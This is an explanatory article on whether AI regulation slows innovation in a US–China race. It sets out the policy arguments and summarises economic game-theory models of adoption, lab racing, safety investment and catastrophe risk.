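# AI regulation and innovation under competition between the United States and China

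## What the dispute is about

AI regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies build artificial intelligence systems, release them and let people use them. Since about 2022, the debate over such rules, especially in the United States, has also been about competition with China. One camp holds that a country that restricts its AI developers will lose to a country that does not. The other holds that well-made rules slow development only slightly, and that a race without them is dangerous for everyone in it, including the winner.

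The companies at issue build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program that has learned its behaviour from very large amounts of text, images and other data. A general-purpose model can write software, explain a contract and plan a chemistry experiment, so its maker cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Lawmakers have to define frontier models by a fixed threshold, which is awkward because the frontier keeps changing. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but has long since been overtaken.

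Rules can apply at different stages of an AI model's development and use. A development rule applies while a company trains and tests the model, and might require it to guard the model against theft or report test results to a government. A release rule determines who may have the model and when, for instance through pre-release testing by an outside body, or through licensing, under which nobody may offer a product until an authority approves it. A use rule punishes what people do with the model without restricting the model itself. The newsletter Navigating AI Risks argued in 2023 that existing law often covers applications such as ChatGPT and uses such as writing an essay, and that the gap is in regulating the underlying model and the company that develops it. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, trusts existing law. "Conduct that is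 illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI," he says in the committee's *Sen. Cruz*, the text of an opening statement from September 2025.

How much a rule slows AI development depends on what it regulates. A law against AI-assisted fraud hardly slows the training of the next model. A release rule delays revenue and user feedback, but the developer can keep training in the meantime. Only a development rule applies directly to building the models, which is what the race is about.

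"Innovation" also needs careful definition, because its usual measures can point in different directions, and a rule could plausibly lower one while raising another. Patents count only the inventions that firms choose to register, and AI companies keep much of what they know secret. Counts of start-ups show whether newcomers can enter, and investment reflects what backers expect. Model capability, usually a test score, is closest to what people mean by the frontier. Adoption is the share of firms and people who use the technology. Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024 and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*), yet on some tests the two countries' best models had nearly drawn level. Sebastian Mallaby suggests on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the contest may depend less on who builds the smartest model than on which country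 puts AI to work across its economy.

### For rules and for restraint

The case for regulating AI starts from harms to people outside the company that develops it. The developer collects the revenue from its model, while the losses fall on others, such as a person whose savings are stolen using a cloned voice or, in the worst case, a population exposed to an engineered pathogen. A firm that weighs only its own costs will therefore spend less on prevention than the public would want, and competition makes this worse because a careful firm can lose ground to a careless one. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, applies this argument to fabricated news and video, which everyone from the model's developer to the advertiser can spread at almost no cost to themselves when there are no labelling rules, disclosure duties or civil penalties.

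Some advocates add that safety protects the industry itself. Scharre and Chilukuri (2024), in *What an American Approach to AI Regulation Should Look Like*, point to the collapse of the exchange FTX, which probably slowed the adoption of cryptocurrency, a nearly unregulated technology. Navigating AI Risks uses the Fukushima nuclear accident in the same way. These examples show that one disaster can set back a whole field, but they are weaker evidence that rules prevent disasters, since Japan had nuclear safety rules and enforced them badly.

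The first argument for restraint is that regulation can delay or prevent AI's benefits. Cruz speaks of higher living standards and of disabled people living more independently, and a rule that delays such things also harms people, most of whom will never know what they missed. The second argument is that rules written before the facts are known may be mistaken, and a mistaken law might last for decades. Scharre and Chilukuri, who favour regulation, point out that Congress last passed major technology legislation in 1996, when most Americans who were online used dial-up, and has not kept it up to date.

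Regulation also burdens small firms more than large ones, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company with ten thousand employees can absorb paperwork that would put a company with ten out of business. This is one reason people are suspicious when large developers ask for rules. Vice President JD Vance told reporters in September 2026 that such requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (IANS, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*, 2026), though the article does not explain what the companies hoped to gain. The usual explanation is that rules keep competitors out. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, cited Europe as a warning in congressional testimony, saying it "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* calls the preferred alternative "permissionless innovation":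 people may try things without asking first, and the law addresses harms as they appear.

Both cases would stand if China had no AI industry at all.

### The race argument

The race argument is the claim that a country should not restrict its AI developers because a rival would then overtake it. When announcing a hearing in May 2025, Cruz said the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025). According to the September statement, Cruz thinks the world risks "an order built on surveillance and coercion" if China wins.

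Vice President Vance had taken a similar line in Paris that February, telling an international summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*. In the same speech, quoted by VOA, he said America's position in AI "is no accident", because an "open regulatory environment" had encouraged its companies to experiment and invest.

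Companies also used the argument to support their own requests when the White House invited comments on its AI plan in 2025. OpenAI, as quoted by Abiri, warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that state laws could weaken competitiveness and national security. Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome", and asked for preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter. Abiri reads these submissions as self-interest presented as patriotism. That may be right about the motive, but the argument could still be sound even if the companies profit from it.

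By September 2026, some of the AI companies had changed their position on slowing development. In 2023, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had told Congress, in testimony quoted by Abiri, that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". He now said that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports President Donald Trump's response the next day, when he told reporters that the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins".

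People who agree that the contest matters still disagree about which policy it favours. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, members of both parties warned that America could lose its edge unless it strengthened safeguards, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). In December, Cruz used the race to defend the chipmaker Nvidia, which was facing criticism over the alleged diversion of its chips to China. *You are not a China hawk if you're taking a chainsaw* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we will lose the AI race without NVIDIA". Others reject the framing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, finds it hard to speak of a race when the two countries want different things from AI, according to Interesting Times with Ross Douthat's *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026).

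Chinese officials use similar language. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping ordering the country in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies". Abiri also quotes Xi in April 2025 calling AI "a strategic technology" and telling the Communist Party's leadership to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges". The computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers" in the party's newspaper. At the United Nations in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony".

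The parallel is imperfect, though. Cruz and OpenAI say outright that rules will make America lose the race. In the Chinese quotations, the competition is explicit, but nobody concludes that China needs lighter rules, and Zhang complains about obstruction from abroad. Abiri infers this reasoning from the way Beijing has softened its draft rules, and concedes that the evidence is circumstantial because the deliberations are closed.

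### Three premises

Abiri calls the policy that follows from the race argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as winning first and tidying up later. For that to be a good bet, three things have to be true:

1. A lead gained by speed lasts. Rivals cannot quickly copy or leapfrog it.
2. Rules cause enough drag to matter. Drag is the delay or cost that a rule adds to developing or releasing a technology, and removing the rule has to yield a real gain in speed.
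3. Being first brings more security than fast, lightly governed release costs.

(Abiri labels the second premise "Low Drag", which is confusing, since it says that the drag is high.)

The argument needs all three premises. If a testing requirement delays every American model by only one week, repealing it gains little, whatever China's intentions. If the requirement causes a six-month delay but Chinese developers match any new American model within four months, repeal brings forward an advantage that soon disappears, while the risks of the untested model may remain. Even if the delay is long and the lead lasts, the country could end up further ahead but less safe if the hurried models give criminals and foreign intelligence services tools they would otherwise lack.

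An argument of this form is weaker than any of its premises. Someone who gave each premise a 70 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the whole argument about a 34 percent chance. But the premises are not really independent. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, puts the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If that is right, a three-month delay would use up between a third and a half of the lead, which makes the second premise look strong. But such a small lead also weakens the first premise, because a rival could plausibly close it.

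A defender of the race argument can reply that the lead need not last for decades if the aim is only to avoid being behind at a dangerous moment. Abiri allows something close to this, that a single year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. This reply rescues the first premise but makes the argument depend more on the third, because its defender must then explain what the leading country would do with that year.

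The division into three premises is Abiri's, and Abiri opposes the argument. The article concludes that all three are false. It also attributes to politicians a more extreme view than most of them express, that every month of speed is worth more than any reduction in risk near-term oversight could bring. Vance wants to "regulate smartly", and Cruz insists that waivers from federal rules are "NOT a free pass". Much of Abiri's criticism does not refute the milder claim that a particular rule may do more harm than good in a close contest.

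The article's evidence on regulatory drag is also uneven. It presents a survey as early data on AI-specific regulation, but the survey asked investors about digital assets, a different market. To show that China does regulate AI companies, Abiri reports that Baidu waited roughly six months for a mandatory security assessment of its chatbot. The example rebuts the claim that Chinese firms are unregulated, but it also shows that regulation can cause substantial drag. Abiri would reply that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard, so the design of a rule matters more than its existence.

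### Who should have which systems

Settling all three premises would still leave open which AI systems the public should have and who should supervise them. A country can develop AI quickly while limiting who may use it. It might restrict its strongest model to a few supervised users, widen access as evidence of safety builds up, or let anyone download an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is released. Open-weight release complicates the race argument on its own terms, because the rival can download the model too. Narrow release also has drawbacks, since companies need customers and a country gains little from models that its people cannot use.

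Proposals differ on who should supervise AI. Trump has claimed to be the only "guardrail" that AI needs, according to The Irish Times' *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence* (2026). Vance would like Congress and the White House to agree on rules so that they last. Scharre and Chilukuri see some appeal in an independent agency like those that oversee medicines and aviation. Sacks told the companies asking for regulation that they could agree not to build superintelligence, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). His suggestion is hard to reconcile with the race argument that whoever holds back alone will lose. If this is true of countries, it is presumably true of companies, and an agreement among American companies would still leave out the Chinese ones.

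Each part of the dispute calls for different evidence. Test scores and release dates bear on the first premise, because they show how far ahead one country is and how long the other takes to catch up. On drag, the most useful studies are natural experiments, which compare firms that a rule affected with similar firms that it didn't. Most concern older technologies, so applying their results to AI requires a further argument. The third premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the same decade both with and without rules. Researchers can use formal models to work out what rivals would do under stated assumptions, and experiments to check whether people behave that way when they play a development race. Case reports of laws and release decisions help most with the fourth question, because they show what governments and companies did under pressure. Surveys also help with that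 question by recording which rules people want and whom they trust to apply them, but they don't measure whether a rule would slow anyone down.

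## Models of one country: how strict a rule should be when its companies compete

A country with no foreign rival would still have to decide how quickly a powerful and possibly dangerous technology should spread, and its companies would still compete with one another. Economists and computer scientists study this simpler problem with formal models. The models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, and most of the disagreement among the modellers is about whether those assumptions fit AI.

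### One government and a risky technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have very harmful uses, a discovery they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector would like to switch back, but some can't. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it was clear that they harmed learning.

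In the model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. In the numerical example, the probability starts at 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to appear. Each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that one is coming, so the probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 such years and about 3 percent after 40.

Switching a sector to the new technology a year earlier gains a year of extra output. The expected loss is the chance that disaster strikes that year, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times everything it would then lose. In the early years the new technology is barely better than the old one and the risk is at its highest, so it is better to wait. Later the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, first in the sectors where misuse would do the least harm.

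Acemoglu and Lensman assume that output grows by 2 percent a year with the old technology and 2.6 percent with the new one, that damage would run from one to five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors using the new technology could not go back. Under these assumptions, the best path takes about 40 years to bring the new technology to every sector. Most adoption comes late, since their formula puts only about 3 percent of sectors on the new technology after 20 years and 29 percent after 30. If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth lengthens the best path because the harm grows along with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay sacrifices little when the eventual benefits are so large.

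The case for waiting depends heavily on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back immediately, there would be no expected loss, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it outperformed the old one. The size of the harm matters too. When the damage is smaller than the benefit, gradual adoption is still best, but faster growth becomes a reason to speed up adoption.

The model's most contested assumption is that society learns about the danger simply as time passes, however few sectors use the technology. Joshua Gans's *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025) shows that the conclusion tends to reverse if regulators learn from use, because faster adoption then reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger still if adoption can be undone. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial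 intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment.

Acemoglu and Lensman anticipate this argument and reply that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they concede that early adoption might teach society something. Both sides are probably right, but about different harms. Some schools have to use chatbots before anyone can learn how they affect schoolchildren, whereas a laboratory can test whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen before anyone else has access.

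Companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early in this model, because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a company's own loss is the square root of the loss to society, and companies finish adopting roughly a dozen years too soon. A tax on each sector could correct this exactly. For a sector where society would lose four times the sector's output and the company would lose only twice that output, the tax under their formula starts at about 71 percent of output, which is close to a ban, and falls to about 12 percent after 40 years without a disaster.

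Setting such taxes would require detailed knowledge of the harm in every sector. A single tax rate is easier, but it can't change the order in which sectors adopt, and that order may be wrong. For example, AI-made disinformation could be profitable for a social media platform but terrible for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that when firms bear less than the full harm, a cruder policy can always improve on doing nothing. Under this policy, the government lets low-harm sectors choose whether to adopt and bars the others from adopting until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, and they see the European Union's separate treatment of "high risk" uses as similar.

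All of this concerns where people use a technology that already exists. None of the firms is trying to be first to build it.

### A race in which each team moves once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

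How much a team minds losing depends on a parameter called enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is happy for a rival to succeed, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have full enmity and capabilities somewhere between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. But the chance of disaster also rises by one percentage point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Both teams gain from further cuts until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, although a team with no competitor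 would have chosen complete safety.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster for the same range of capability:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |

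More teams usually raise the risk of disaster. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners, because a large field then makes a weak, reckless winner unlikely. But the benefit is small and appears only where the risk was already low. With enmity at half its maximum and a capability range four times as wide as the safety range, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 percent to 4.0 percent.

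Information about capabilities is harmful in this model, which surprised the modellers. A team that knows it is weak has a strong incentive to take risks with safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader also cuts safety, to stop its rival from trying to overtake. With full enmity, a team that leads by 0.3 can do this with a safety level of just 0.3. The danger is greatest when capabilities are public and the teams are close.

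This result isn't enough to conclude that AI companies should keep their progress secret, because the teams in the model choose only once, at the same time, and can't respond to what they later see. In a longer contest, information could also help rivals check that the others are holding back.

### A prize for arriving first and a shared hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs passing through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) doubles every six months whatever the lab does. The lab puts 5 percent of its compute into safety research and decides how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers.

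One of the three labs wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5 but doesn't guarantee the prize. A catastrophe at any lab, by which Gan means a loss of control over an AI with goals its developers did not intend, ruins all three. A lab that speeds up therefore keeps the whole benefit of its head start but counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds.

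Gan then asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the running total of the monthly risk, before a lab would accept it. If one rule binds all three labs, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, which just covers the cost of receiving profits later. A racing lab requires 8.3 percent. This is the sum of the same 0.25, another 0.5 because the lab ignores the danger to the other two, and 7.5 because the delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

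Three racing labs put half their compute into capability research, get through takeoff in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint profit, takeoff lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 percent.

The common rule is very severe, however. It allows only 0.06 percent of compute for capability research. Takeoff finishes at all only because compute keeps doubling, so that by month 69 each lab owns nearly 3,000 times as much as it did at the start. A government would be more likely to consider something milder, and here Gan's formula for arrival dates is useful. With his figures for growth and returns to research, a lab that puts x percent of its compute into capability research arrives after T months, where

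2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

At full speed, x is 50, the square root is 1, and the right-hand side is 2^1.5, so T is 18 months. Halving the research share to 25 percent raises the square root to 1.414. The bracket is 1.828, so the right-hand side is 3.586, or 2^1.842, and T is 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months.

Halving research compute therefore adds about four months, rather than the 18 one might expect. Gan assumes diminishing returns, with research speed rising with the square root of compute, so halving compute would by itself stretch 18 months to about 25. Growth in compute reduces the delay further, because a slower lab does its later work with more chips. If this is roughly right, a limit on research could slow progress much less than the size of the limit suggests.

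The same formula, together with the risks Gan reports, shows what different common limits would achieve:

| Compute for capability research at every lab | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 18 months | 75% |
| 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 5% | 33 months | 40% |
| 0.06% (best for the labs jointly) | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that adopts the strictest limit alone achieves much less. If one of the three cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow down only from 50 percent to 35, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57. This reduction is 27 percent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of it comes from the lab's own restraint, since the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent if its rivals had not slowed down.

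The number of labs also greatly affects the risk. With two labs, the risk is 53 percent and takeoff lasts almost 28 months. With four, each lab devotes all the compute it can to capability research, and the risk reaches 81 percent. The industry's total danger for a given research share is the same in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from stronger competition. Armstrong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different approach. The conclusion is awkward for competition policy, which usually treats more rivals as a good thing.

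### Full openness and the White House Accord

Gan's most unexpected result is that all three labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, without being ordered to, if each published its capability findings immediately. They would then work from the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead or gain by rushing. Research at any lab would also bring the same danger closer for everyone in proportion to the benefit.

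Companies today are less open than this. When they release an open-weight model, they usually keep their newest methods and current research to themselves. Gan points out that even a delay in publishing, or private research on the side, would restore part of the race. He leaves out that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. The catastrophe in his model is a loss of control, so any harm from criminals using the findings isn't counted. The result explains why labs hurry, but it is a weak argument for publishing everything.

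Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to safety controls and audits from September 2026. The accord sets no limit on speed, so every lab gains as much as before from hurrying, and the race continues. This result follows almost directly from how he set up the model. In a more informative calculation, he assumes that audits would raise every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. The labs respond by racing harder and put 75 percent of their compute into capability research, but the risk still falls from 75 to 54 percent.

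Gan stresses that a common rule would achieve much more, reducing the risk to 4 percent with the same safety effort. But a fall of 21 percentage points is not trivial, and it is larger than the reduction a single lab achieves by almost stopping its research. The model can't show whether the accord's audits would have any such effect.

### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

Several of the model's most striking figures are inputs. The 18 months that racing takes and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for slowing American AI development. Gan describes them as a scenario, not as estimates. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then adjusted the strength of the contest until the model reproduced that share. The model's own result is the comparison between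 racing and a common rule.

He repeated the exercise with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Under a common rule, the labs then keep 0.72 percent of their compute in capability research, and the risk falls to 3.8 percent. By the arrival formula, that compute share means a takeoff of about 48 months. The gap in risk between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

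The explanation for the gap is less stable, because it depends on the scenario and on which cause is removed first. In the 75 percent scenario, removing the prize for speed first closes 91 percent of the gap. If each lab is first made to count all the danger it creates, removing the prize accounts for only 39 percent, which makes the average 65 percent. In the milder scenario the average falls to 44 percent, so the prize is no longer the larger cause.

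If the risk is below about 12 percent, the set-up breaks down because no level of competition makes labs settle on a research share of exactly half. Their wish for earlier profits and their indifference to the danger they impose on one another already push them past it. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which are below that threshold. Those surveys did not cover a takeoff at full speed, for which the risk should be higher, so they don't refute his scenario, but they do mean that the headline figures reflect a pessimistic view of AI. At a 5 percent risk, an extra month at full speed reduces the hazard by only 0.31 percent, barely above the 0.25 percent at which the common rule would stop slowing the labs down.

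Gan's result is less sensitive to the length of takeoff. Racing remained much more dangerous than coordination for every length he tried, from 9 to 36 months, although for the shortest ones he had to drop the assumption that racing labs devote half their compute to research.

A more fundamental assumption of the model is that waiting improves safety, because safety knowledge builds up month by month even if the labs pause their capability research. Without that assumption, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, so even a common rule would not slow the labs down. Joshua Gans's objection to Acemoglu and Lensman applies here in a different form. If researchers can learn to control advanced models only by building and studying them, they learn less each month in a slower race.

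Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint profits. It also ignores consumers who would like better AI sooner and people outside the industry whom a catastrophe would hurt. Counting the consumers would favour a shorter delay and counting the others a longer one, so his 69 months isn't necessarily the best delay for society.

### When companies can watch and respond

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it. They can't reward a rival for holding back or punish it for breaking away, so he concludes that a voluntary promise to go slowly would fail. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can instead speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and each sees what the other does.

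Safety knowledge in their model advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance its capability. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety knowledge. Once capability exceeds that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. Pacing means advancing capability only as fast as safety knowledge does.

What happens depends on how dangerous it is to cross the line. Suppose safety advances at half of top speed, and a unit of progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 2 while lowering its rival's at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, the profits of each grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time. If a firm's rival is going to race whatever happens, a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up growth of 1. Those two numbers are the thresholds:

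- When the hazard is below 0.5, racing pays even if both firms do it, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between 0.5 and 1, each firm prefers to pace if the other paces and to race if the other races. Either pattern can last.
- Above 1, a firm would rather slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is no longer stable.

In the middle range, both firms are better off pacing, but each races because it expects the other to. A promise to pace could work there if each firm believed that cheating would make the other return to full speed. This view of voluntary restraint is much more hopeful than Gan's, but it requires firms to fear the disaster enough. Firms that believe the risk is low, or expect to lose less from a disaster than society would, race anyway, and a rule would have to change their incentives as well as their expectations.

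Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can see only the models their rivals have deployed, with a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that cheats can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could help by revealing progress earlier.

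Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because a team that can act only once uses information about a rival to decide how much safety to give up, while firms that compete repeatedly can use it to catch cheating. AI companies release new models every few months and watch one another closely, so the repeated version seems closer to their situation, at least until one of them believes that the next model will decide the contest.

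That exception may be important. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to artificial general intelligence in which the winner gains a large advantage and a failure harms everyone. The players race regardless of how large the catastrophe would be. One possible reason is that the disaster would hit a company whoever caused it, so holding back offers little protection and gives up the prize. Fudenberg and Koh get the opposite result at high risk because a firm that slows down in their model can make itself safer and still has profits to protect while it waits. It isn't possible to tell which model fits from companies' statements about danger, since a company could sincerely believe that AI may be catastrophic and race in either case.

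### A weak rule in the wrong place

In the models so far, all the companies do the same job. In practice, one company often builds a general-purpose AI model and others adapt it, for instance into a tool for doctors or a chatbot for a travel agency. A government that prefers to regulate uses would place its safety requirements on the companies that adapt the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this can leave the final product less safe than it would be with no rule.

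In the simplest version of the model, the developer first invests in safety and the adapter then adds more. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. If the companies split the revenue equally and have the same costs, then without regulation each adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, for a total of 0.5, and earns a profit of 0.1875.

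Now the government requires the adapter's product to reach 0.49, a standard the product already exceeds. The developer realises that the adapter must meet the standard in any case, so it cuts its own contribution to zero. The adapter does all the work and stops at 0.49, which leaves the product slightly less safe than before. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the adapter's falls to about 0.005.

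With these numbers, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the required level. A standard of 0.38 would therefore reduce safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below what the companies had provided voluntarily. A requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. Laufer and colleagues prove that some range of requirements backfires however the two companies split the revenue, as long as neither takes all of it.

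Rules on both companies can work better than no rules. If the rules require the developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have preferred this outcome from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this as one reason companies might ask for regulation sincerely, rather than to keep competitors out.

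The backfiring result depends on modeling assumptions, though. It doesn't occur in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models one developer serving several competing adapters, describes the bargaining over fees in more detail, and bases the benefit of safety work on how AI errors decline with more training data. In this model, minimum standards raise investment in safety whether they apply to the developer or the adapters, although strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. The paper covers everyday failures such as toxic replies and bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophes. In both models, companies invest in safety because accidents cost them money or customers pay for reliability, so they have little reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

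## Models of two rival countries: what happens when only one restrains its developers

A common rule can end a race between American companies because one government has authority over all of them, but no government has authority over both American and Chinese companies. Congress could limit how fast domestic labs train new models and require foreign firms to meet American standards before selling in the United States, but it couldn't control what a lab in Beijing trains. Other countries are also unlikely to copy the leader's rules voluntarily. *AI regulation*, which treats digital regulation as a game between governments, predicts fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because countries have too much at stake to accept another country's rules.

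A country that slows down alone gives up speed and still faces the danger its rival creates. How much it gives up depends on how quickly the rival can catch up.

### How a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a second country to his model of the takeoff period. The leading country is at the start of takeoff and the follower is six months behind. The follower always develops AI as fast as it can, and it gains safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader. Its speed at any moment is

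a × e^(γt) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's, on a scale that runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end. Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a and grows as e^(γt) because the follower keeps adding chips. The ratio φ(F_B)/φ(0) rises from 1 to 10 over the takeoff because better models help researchers build the next ones.

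The rest is diffusion, meaning what the follower learns from the leader. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap, about 10.6 percent in Gan's main example. If the follower overtakes the leader, diffusion drops to zero because the follower has nothing left to learn.

Diffusion gives a halted leader more time than its lead suggests. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. If the lead is six months, meaning the follower would cover the gap in six months at its present speed, the follower is advancing about 16.7 points a month. Roughly 3.4 points come from its own research and 13.3 from what it learns from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower has less to learn each month as the gap narrows. It closes 69 points in the first six months and needs another six to close the remaining 31. By the end, it is advancing only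 the 3.4 points a month that come from its own research.

In this simplified version, catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Here u is 3.9 and δ is 0.133, which gives 12 months.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan took it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then calculated how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion for the two figures to be consistent. The result was about 80 percent. With an eight-month lead and the same catch-up time, it would be 58 percent. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in about six months, so a leader that overestimates how much its rival is copying also overestimates how long it can pause before losing its lead.

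A leader can slow down and still stay ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's main example, that research runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same capability. Because speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader needs only about 0.86 percent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent in a race. The 0.06 percent limit that was best for the labs in the one-country model is too strict, because the follower would overtake after about 14 months.

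### Rules that lower one country's risk and raise the world's

A government could cap the danger that its labs create each month, forcing them to slow down when they would otherwise exceed the cap. It could also require them to use models several months old for their AI research. If the follower country is ignored, the cap lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and the older-model rule lowers it to 68 percent. If the follower is racing, both rules raise the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world.

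| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from both | Chance if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Caps its monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Does research with older models | 87% | 97% |
| Puts 25% of compute into safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Puts 25% into safety and only 5% into capability research | 41% | 86% |
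| Pauses for 12 months but continues safety research | 29% | 94% |

The cap on monthly risk backfires because it slows the leader in the second half of the capability scale, where three-quarters of the danger in a full-speed takeoff arises. A racing leader crosses that half in the last three of its 18 months. A capped leader takes longer, and the follower, which keeps learning from it, almost catches up but has much less safety knowledge. Both countries then have highly capable, dangerous AI programmes at the same time. The follower's contribution to total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47, far outweighing the fall in the leader's from 67 to 49.

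The strongest support for the race argument in these models is that a rule can work as intended at home and still leave everyone, including the country that adopted it, in more danger.

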